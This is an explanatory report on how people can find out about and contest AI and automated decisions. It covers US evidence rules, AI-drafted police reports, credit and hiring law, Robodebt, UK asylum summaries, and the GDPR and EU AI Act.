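In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert who relies on AI to show that the method is reliable and fits the facts of the case. But the rule does not clearly apply when someone without expertise presents the output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin says no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

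In August 2025 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a possible solution, Rule 707, which would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Of the 59 written comments the committee received by the deadline, three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

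Some critics thought the rule premature because they saw no problem yet, while the ACLU and others replied that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. Many found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Others feared the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought good independent tests of the software could be enough.

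*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft rule that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under an accompanying note, judges should consider whether outsiders have tested the system and whether the other side has enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain the process, judges should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can establish through validation studies that the error rate is low.

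On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study this draft further before seeking more comments, and it reported that decision to the judiciary's main rules committee in June. It then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. The rule is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

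Even if the committee adopts Rule 707, it will do little for defendants like Johnson and Miles. The rule covers AI output that a party presents at trial, but prosecutors in both cases kept the search out of the evidence. It could even give prosecutors another reason to present only the witness who later picked the defendant from a line-up. Defendants in that position need disclosure laws such as Maryland's.

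### Police reports drafted by AI

Police also use AI to write reports. In 2024, Axon, which makes body cameras, launched Draft One, a program that drafts a report from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer then edits and signs it. Prosecutors use these reports to decide on charges, and officers often reread them before they testify.

Suppose an officer shouts "stop reaching" during an arrest, and a police report drafted with AI includes a sentence saying that the suspect reached for his waistband. The officer may have seen this happen, or the language model may have inferred it from the shout and the officer may have left it in because it sounded right. After months of rereading the report, the officer may sincerely remember the movement. The first draft would show whether the sentence came from the software or the officer.

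The digital rights group EFF reported in July 2025 that Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports, did not keep the AI's original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid creating disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. The body-camera recording usually survives, which puts defendants in a better position than patients whose AI scribe has erased the audio. But it cannot show what the officer saw outside the camera's view.

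Some prosecutors have been wary too. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police not to send it reports written with AI. The office had seen one that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 524 has required police to keep the first draft of any report written with an AI program. They must store it for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it processed. The final report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. A 2025 Utah law requires a disclosure and a similar confirmation, but doesn't require police to save the draft.

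The California law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's own statement. That is fair to an officer who corrected the software's mistake, but it may make the draft harder to use when questioning an officer who left a mistake in. The law does not require prosecutors to send the draft to the defence automatically, so a lawyer may have to request it, but can at least learn from the notice in the report that it exists.

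## What can applicants for jobs, credit, benefits or asylum find out?

Craig Johnson and Tybear Miles could ask a judge to order disclosure because the state had put them on trial. People turned down by a bank, employer or government office usually have no trial in which to ask, and what they can find out depends on what they applied for. In the United States, people refused credit have had useful rights since the 1970s, and newer rules on automated decisions are partly based on them.

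### How a refused borrower finds an error

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an "adverse action notice", normally within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't simply write that she failed to reach the required score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the files used in many of these decisions, in which companies called credit bureaus record people's loans, late payments and unpaid debts.

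Suppose a woman applies for a car loan and the lender's software refuses it. Her notice gives an unpaid debt as the main reason. Because the lender used a credit report, it must also name the bureau that supplied the report, disclose the credit score it used, and tell her she has 60 days to request a free copy. She orders one and finds a $4,000 medical debt that belongs to someone with a similar name.

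If a loan applicant disputes an entry in her credit report, the bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and must correct or delete anything that it finds wrong or cannot verify. She can then have the bureau send the correction to any lender that received her report in the previous six months. Patients lack the same protection against unverifiable entries, because a clinic can leave a disputed examination in a medical record even if nobody can show that it took place.

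Some people who check their credit reports find errors that lenders and credit bureaus have missed. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people reviewed their reports with a researcher's help. Of all participants, about a quarter disputed at least one potentially important error, about a fifth got a report changed, and 13% had a credit score change as a result.

The process can still fail the woman with the medical debt. The bureau will usually ask the debt collector whether the debt is hers, and the collector may look in the same faulty records and say yes. The debt then stays in the file unless she sues, although she can add a short statement. Even if the bureau deletes the debt, the lender has no duty to reconsider the loan, so she has to apply again. By then, someone else may have bought the car.

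The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, can also enforce the FCRA, but enforcement can be slow. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) describes a case in which a California court first dismissed the CFPB's claims against a credit reporting company because they were filed too late. The court let the claims proceed in October 2025, after the CFPB alleged that both sides had mistakenly left the company out of an agreement to suspend the deadline.

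An applicant can be wrongly refused even when her file is correct. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines a loan applicant who is told she was refused because of her short credit history and high debts relative to income. She understands the reasons, but she cannot test whether a slightly longer history would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. If the software gives too much weight to a short history, the dispute process will not catch the error, because it checks only the data in her file.

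### Are hidden applicant scores like credit reports?

Rejected job applicants usually learn much less. American employers generally don't have to explain why they turned someone down. The main exception comes from the FCRA, which also covers background checks. An employer that buys a background report must tell the applicant so in a separate document, get her written permission, and give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it.

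In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps large employers screen applicants, seeking the same protection against AI scores. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they also seek to represent other job seekers. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) reports their allegations that Eightfold collected personal data on more than a billion workers and scored applicants from zero to five, and that low scorers were screened out before a human saw their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

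The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold acts like a credit bureau, because it gathers and evaluates information about people and supplies the results to employers for hiring decisions. If so, its scores are "consumer reports" under the FCRA, and applicants should have had a chance to see them and correct mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) says the information Eightfold gathered allegedly included social media profiles. The plaintiffs do not allege that the scores discriminate.

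Eightfold disputes this and asked the court in April to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It argues that it isn't a consumer reporting agency because it analyses information that applicants themselves provide and makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use.

Much therefore depends on where the data came from. A program that only ranks the CVs an employer has received looks like an office tool, but a company that adds data from elsewhere that the applicant never submitted and may not know about looks more like a bureau. The case began in a California state court and has moved to federal court. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described the question as still undecided on 1 October.

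A win would help applicants correct some errors more than others. If Eightfold's data left out six years of an applicant's work, she could prove it with payslips. It would be much harder to prove that she isn't an introvert, or that she deserved a score of 4 instead of 2. The FCRA also lets agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file they show a person who asks, so she might see her score only if it was part of the report the employer had to give her before rejecting her.

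### An age limit that one rejection could not reveal

Even an applicant who sees her own score cannot tell from it whether the software treats older people worse. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, accused an online tutoring company of setting its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC said this excluded more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

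No single rejection would have shown this. Suppose an employer turns down 90% of all applicants. If age makes no difference and each decision is independent, the chance that ten older applicants all fail is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If each applicant has an independent 90% chance of rejection, regardless of age, ten older friends who compared notes would learn very little from finding that they had all been rejected, because this would happen about 35% of the time. The chance that 200 older applicants would all be rejected is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. An investigator with all 200 results could be almost certain that something was wrong, even though each applicant had received an ordinary rejection.

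Stewart credits the EEOC's success to its ability to examine results across applicants, but one applicant also supplied an important clue. According to the EEOC's complaint, she applied with her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. She then sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

Her test worked because the alleged rule was a simple age limit. A program that learned from past hiring decisions might score applicants with long careers slightly lower, and changing only the birth date would not reveal that. An applicant could change other details too, but an employer may treat a false application as dishonest, and most people would never think to send one.

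### Who holds the data on Workday's applicants

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege discrimination of this less obvious kind. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening features from Workday, a maker of human resources software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggested that a computer had made the decision, but it didn't show why he was rejected. Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability, and three more named applicants have since joined him.

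Workday says it does not reject anyone. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Judge Rita Lin replied that this contradicts Mobley's allegations, and that a low score might itself count as a recommendation not to hire. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

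Her rulings distinguish what Workday's software does from what its customers choose to do with it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, cites the court's spreadsheet example. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not responsible. Workday may be responsible, however, if its own AI screens people out. The age claim therefore covers only applications that went through AI features the employer had switched on, and applicants cannot see those settings.

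In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers, to help them look for a pattern. The court refused because Workday's contracts give employers ownership of the data. In July it added that Workday does not possess the data either, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. The court also let Workday withhold its own tests for bias in one of the disputed tools, because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice.

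Both rulings have reasonable grounds. A software company shouldn't hand over millions of strangers' job applications lightly, and companies might test less if their opponents could get every result. But together the rulings leave applicants with little beyond their own rejections, unless they can get data from the employers. Getting that data could have drawbacks for applicants. Under one plan filed with the court in August 2025, people who wanted to join the case would have learned that the employers they had applied to would receive their names.

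The case continues, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California's discrimination law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on age bias, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Strydom reports that on 10 November Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to run the case as a full class action, and that the court will hear the request on 9 March 2027.

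### What Colorado and California will require in 2027

Two states will soon give applicants more information without a lawsuit. Colorado's new law on automated decisions and California's new privacy regulations both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers employment, credit, housing, education, health care, insurance and public benefits. California's regulations leave out the last two. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the rules, which differ most in the software they cover:

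| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Its output replaces human decision-making |
| Organisations covered | Of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
| Before the decision | Notice that the organisation uses such software; a prominent public notice is enough | Notice that also explains how the software works and what rights people have |
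| After the decision | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain description of the software's role | On request, the output and how the business used it |
| Correction | Wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions | No special right for automated decisions, only the general privacy right |
| Human reconsideration | On request, if "commercially reasonable" | Either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with exceptions |

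Suppose 500 people apply for a warehouse job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. One woman comes 310th because the software missed six years of experience on her CV.

In Colorado, the employer must tell her within 30 days what part the software played. She can ask for the kinds and sources of data it used, request her own data, and have the missing years restored. She cannot demand that the employer correct her rank. She can ask for a trained person to review the application without simply accepting the software's output, but an employer that has filled the job may argue that a review isn't commercially reasonable.

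In California, she could ask for the output itself, because no human considered her application. She might still have no right to opt out or appeal. Employers don't have to offer either if they use the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job and it doesn't discriminate unlawfully. She would need data on the other 499 applicants to know whether it discriminates.

California's rules do not apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret an applicant's rank, analyses it together with her CV and other relevant information, and has the power to change the result. An applicant could therefore lose her rights under the rules even if the recruiter missed an error.

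Colorado's law mostly extends the credit model to other decisions, and a lender can often meet both sets of duties with a single notice. Enforcement is weaker than in credit, because people can sue under the FCRA but only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix seems possible.

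The law also replaced a stricter one, passed in 2024, that never took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the earlier law would have required organisations to assess the effects of high-risk AI and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new law drops those duties and relies on notices and individual requests. That makes sense for errors an applicant can recognise, such as a job missing from her CV, but it does little about a bias that appears only across hundreds of applicants. Other discrimination laws still apply, but under them she has the same problem as Mobley.

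The attorney general must still settle some details in final rules, due by 1 January, and held a hearing on an interim draft on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for that hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another 12 months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the draft would let organisations avoid responsibility.

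A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The company sued in April 2026 over the earlier version. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended because of the case. Applicants therefore cannot count on the attorney general to enforce the law's duties when they begin in January.

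### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used automated decisions about people who had received benefits to collect money from them, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but the people affected faced the same difficulties in challenging the decisions.

People on benefits reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's payments agency, every two weeks. The more they earned in a fortnight, the less they received. The tax office had records of their earnings over a whole year. Robodebt compared the two by dividing the yearly figure by 26 and assuming the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

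Take a woman who earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earns nothing while on benefits. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,200 = $15,600, and the software spreads it evenly:

$15,600 ÷ 26 = $600 a fortnight.

She now appears to have hidden $600 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $250 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $3,250, although she owes nothing.

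Averaging income works for someone with steady earnings all year, but people who need unemployment benefits often have irregular ones. Before Robodebt, staff would typically ask employers for payroll records when the figures did not match. Robodebt left this to recipients, who were sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. If they did not answer or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the government calculated the debt from the average. Some people had moved and never saw the letter. They learned of the debt from a collection agency or when the government took their tax refund.

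These people had a strong motive to object and often knew they had reported honestly. But the letters did not clearly explain the averaging, so many could not tell where the figure had come from. Some paid because they assumed the government must be right.

Other recipients objected, and some won their appeals. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal and continued to use averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not find them and use the same argument. Recipients began to compare their experiences publicly in a campaign called #NotMyDebt, and journalists reported on those experiences.

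Stopping the averaging took a court case. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, but Centrelink then cancelled her debt, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato also sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt. In its 2023 report, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned about the method in 2014, before the scheme began.

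In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. The judge who approved a class action settlement in June 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the royal commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

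### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Asylum seekers in the United Kingdom may not know that software has had any part in their cases, whereas people who received Robodebt letters at least knew that someone claimed they owed money. The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, has tested a tool that uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts for caseworkers. In the interview, an official asks the applicant what happened to her and why she fears going home. A caseworker then studies the transcript and decides whether to believe her and whether she qualifies for protection.

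Between May and December 2024, the Home Office tested an AI tool that writes summaries for asylum caseworkers and another that searches information about applicants' home countries. Both are meant to help caseworkers with time-consuming work, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). EIN, a British service for immigration lawyers, reports that the summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case.

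Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed from the trial the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in them, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Byline Times (2025) cites a report that half of those who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. Some also complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from, which slows checking.

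The 9% is therefore the share of summaries that were faulty before specialists screened them. The screening protected applicants in the trial from the errors that the specialists caught. If the Home Office used the tool for 1,000 interviews at the same error rate without screening the summaries, about 90 faulty ones would reach caseworkers. If specialists kept reading every summary, their time would offset some of the 23 minutes saved. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows whether errors were more common for particular nationalities or languages, or in complex cases.

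An omission from the summary could do serious harm. Suppose a man says that police arrested him twice, and the summary mentions only one arrest. If his written statement describes both, the caseworker may think that his account has changed and doubt the rest of it. The caseworker could find the second arrest in the transcript, but has no obvious reason to look there if they trust the summary.

The applicant would not see the summary. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, the Home Office does not share the tools' output with asylum seekers and apparently does not tell them about the AI. An undated government answer said the summary tool was not yet in operational use. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked how the department keeps faulty summaries from caseworkers. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied for the Home Office that the tool follows the "Human in the Loop" principle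 and cannot decide a claim.

Colorado's law similarly excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer and do not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. This means an office does not have to send a notice every time someone uses such a tool to shorten a document. But a summary can change a decision by leaving something out, and the reviewer may be less likely to question an omission than a low score.

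An asylum seeker in the UK can get a copy of his interview transcript and, if he is refused, a letter giving the reasons. If the letter says he described only one arrest, he or his lawyer can point to the page where he described a second. If it says only that his account was inconsistent, they may spend the appeal explaining his memory, unaware that the caseworker might never have read that page.

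## What do general rights of access and explanation provide?

American law gives a refused borrower different rights from a rejected job applicant. In the European Union, people also have general rights that apply to nearly every organisation, public or private. Most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data whether or not AI is involved.

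### What people can ask for under the GDPR

The GDPR places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. The controller is usually the deployer, but a company that supplies scores to deployers can be one too.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller whether it holds data about them and get a copy. The controller must also explain what it uses the data for, who receives it, and where it came from if the person did not supply it. The right covers judgements, such as credit scores, as well as facts. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data.

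The first copy is free, and the controller normally has one month to answer. The person doesn't have to give a reason. In 2023 the Court ruled in favour of a patient in Germany who wanted a free copy of their dental records to prepare a malpractice claim against the dentist.

Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about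 the logic involved" in all these decisions.

A controller can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. Under guidelines that European privacy regulators endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

If a reviewer meets that standard, however, Article 22 no longer applies, and the person loses the clearest basis for demanding an explanation. A borrower could still get a copy of her data and learn that she scored 412, but the lender might not have to tell her why. So in many disputes the controller tries to prove that a human really made the decision, and the affected person tries to disprove it with much less information.

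### A credit score can be a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells scores that predict whether a customer will pay. After a lender refused someone a loan based on SCHUFA's information, the applicant asked the agency to explain. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms. It would not say which data it had used or how much each item counted, because it considered this a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, make the lending decisions.

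In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that last argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the customer might get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Court left German judges to decide whether German law authorised this kind of scoring.

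The reasoning could extend to companies that score job applicants. Eightfold's defence in the American lawsuit is that it makes software for employers to use internally, which resembles SCHUFA's failed argument.

But a customer may find it hard to show that a lender drew strongly on a score. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of its low-scoring applicants, while another has staff examine each file and refuses 60%. An applicant would get the same refusal letter from either bank, even though the first clearly draws strongly on the score and the second may not.

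### An explanation for a phone customer

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna refused the customer's request to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already complied.

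On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that it used her age, address and payment history, and that she would have passed without the two late payments in her file. She would then know which entries to check. If the late payments belonged to someone else, she could ask for a correction and contest the refusal.

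BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, draws a broader conclusion from the judgment. It argues that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to recognise a possible breach of their rights, because otherwise they would not know what to complain about. The Court connected the explanation to the right to contest a decision, but it did not require controllers to supply evidence about how their systems treat other people, which someone would often need to recognise discrimination.

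A controller can no longer automatically refuse a request by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that national law cannot exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision had done.

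This is more favourable to the affected person than the test in New Jersey, where a defendant must show a particular need before a judge will order a company to disclose its source code. In the EU, someone independent can examine the secret before the affected person has to say what might be wrong with it. The affected person may still see very little, because the authority can decide that the company's interest outweighs theirs. Few people would take a dispute over a refused phone contract to the EU's highest court.

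### What Uber and Ola had to tell their drivers

Three decisions by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023 had already shown how much people can get from these rights. Drivers had brought the cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, with support from a British union of app-based drivers. The drivers worked mainly in Britain but sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

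Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that six Uber drivers wanted to know how the software influenced their work. They asked for their personal data and for information on how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. A driver whose earnings fall may suspect that the app is offering him worse rides, but he can't tell from his phone whether that is the cause or whether demand was low that week.

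The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares in advance. It considered these to be automated decisions with significant effects, since they influence how much a driver earns. Uber also had to disclose data from its profiles of drivers, and ratings in a form that did not identify passengers. Ola had to explain its "fraud probability scores", which drivers might not have known existed, and the earnings profiles it used to allocate work.

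Both companies had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help drivers cheat the system. The court was not persuaded that this justified withholding everything. It also rejected the argument that the drivers were abusing their right of access by making requests as part of a union campaign. (Whether a union or another organisation should make such requests on people's behalf is a separate question.)

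The drivers did not receive the software or the records of other drivers. They could use the explanations to check whether Uber had the right facts about them. They would have had to pool their own data to find out whether Uber paid some groups of drivers less for the same trip.

### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

In another of the cases, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud, and the drivers lost their work as a result. They said that their dismissal was automated and that Uber had not told them clearly enough what they were accused of doing.

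Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that a specialist team in Kraków, Poland, investigated each suspicion, and that at least two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The lower court accepted this in 2021. Requiring two reviewers to agree looked stricter than many of the procedures that lawmakers rely on.

The appeal court wanted proof that the reviewers had influenced the decisions. Turki writes that, for three of the four drivers, Uber could not show that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome, and that nobody had heard the drivers' side. Uber had also said little about the reviewers' qualifications. The court concluded that the reviewers' role in these decisions was hardly more than symbolic.

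A reviewer who had only the software's fraud signals could confirm that they were there, but would have to ask the driver to learn that he had an innocent reason for an odd route. Because the decisions legally counted as automated, Uber had to explain them to the three drivers. In October 2023 a Dutch judge found that Uber had still not told two of them enough and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

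The ruling puts the burden of proof on the organisation that has the evidence. An insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, would struggle to meet that burden.

But the test concerns what a reviewer can do, and a well-qualified reviewer can still accept nearly everything the AI suggests. The doctors in the experiments on automation bias were free to reject the AI's suggestions and had the training to do so. Most of their reviews would probably count as meaningful human involvement, including those in which a doctor gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, and the patients would then have no claim under Article 22.

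### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act should help people in that position, because it covers decisions in which a human takes part. Two of its articles directly concern the affected person, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum.

If a deployer uses one of these systems to make or help make decisions about people, Article 26(11) requires it to tell them so, whether or not they ask. An introductory passage in the Act adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation.

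Article 86 gives a person the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a bank's software scores a loan applicant, and an employee refuses the loan after reading the score and checking the applicant's payslips. If the employee really weighed the evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Under the AI Act, the bank would have to tell the applicant that it used the system and, if she asked, explain how far the score influenced the employee and what else counted against her. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act applies only where EU law does not already provide one,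 so if the software had made the decision alone, she would rely on the GDPR instead.

The bank could probably satisfy Article 86 by saying that the score counted heavily and that her income was too low. BEUC wants the explanation to also help people discover that a system used biased data or lacked effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants deployers to explain harmful decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they decline to explain. The article doesn't explicitly require any of this, and BEUC is asking for official guidelines that would interpret it generously.

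Several groups of people get less from these articles, or nothing at all:

- Patients often fall outside both. AI that reads scans is usually high-risk because it is part of a medical device, which the Act regulates separately from the Annex III uses. Article 26(2) requires a hospital to assign someone to oversee the system, but neither Article 26(11) nor Article 86 requires it to tell the patient about the AI or explain its role.
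- Suspects may not learn about police AI. For law enforcement, Article 26(11) refers to an older directive that lets countries delay or omit information to protect an investigation. Other laws can also restrict the right to an explanation.
- An asylum seeker may have no rights over a tool that only prepares a file. Annex III covers AI that helps officials examine asylum claims, but a system that performs a narrow or preparatory task can escape the high-risk category if it does not profile people. The developer of a tool that summarises interviews could try to use this exemption.
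- People affected by older software may have to wait. The Act largely exempts systems already in use when its high-risk rules begin, unless someone significantly changes their design. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 also excludes the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, such as software that helps manage traffic or the supply of electricity.

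### When the new rights begin

On 29 June 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The delay affects the two articles differently. Article 26 is among the high-risk rules in Chapter III, so deployers do not have to notify anyone under it until December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter, on enforcement and remedies, which has the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so read literally, the right to an explanation already applies. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in Chapter III. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk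 system to explain until December 2027.

A court would have to settle that argument. In the meantime, a borrower is on firmer ground if she relies on the GDPR. On 5 December 2026 the main rights stood as follows:

| Right | When it applies | What the person gets | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (GDPR, Article 15) | An organisation uses data about the person | A copy of the data, with its uses, recipients and source | Yes |
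| Explanation and challenge (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | How the system used the data, and usually a human review | Yes |
| Notice (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | An Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about the person | The fact that the deployer uses the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | A significant decision based on an Annex III system's output | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Open to dispute until 2 December 2027 |

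### Proposals to change the GDPR

The rights that already apply may become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR. The Commission says the package is meant to make European businesses more competitive, and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

A controller can already refuse or charge for an access request if it can show that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission's proposed addition, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, would let controllers do the same when someone abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Controllers would need to establish the abuse only to a "reasonable level".

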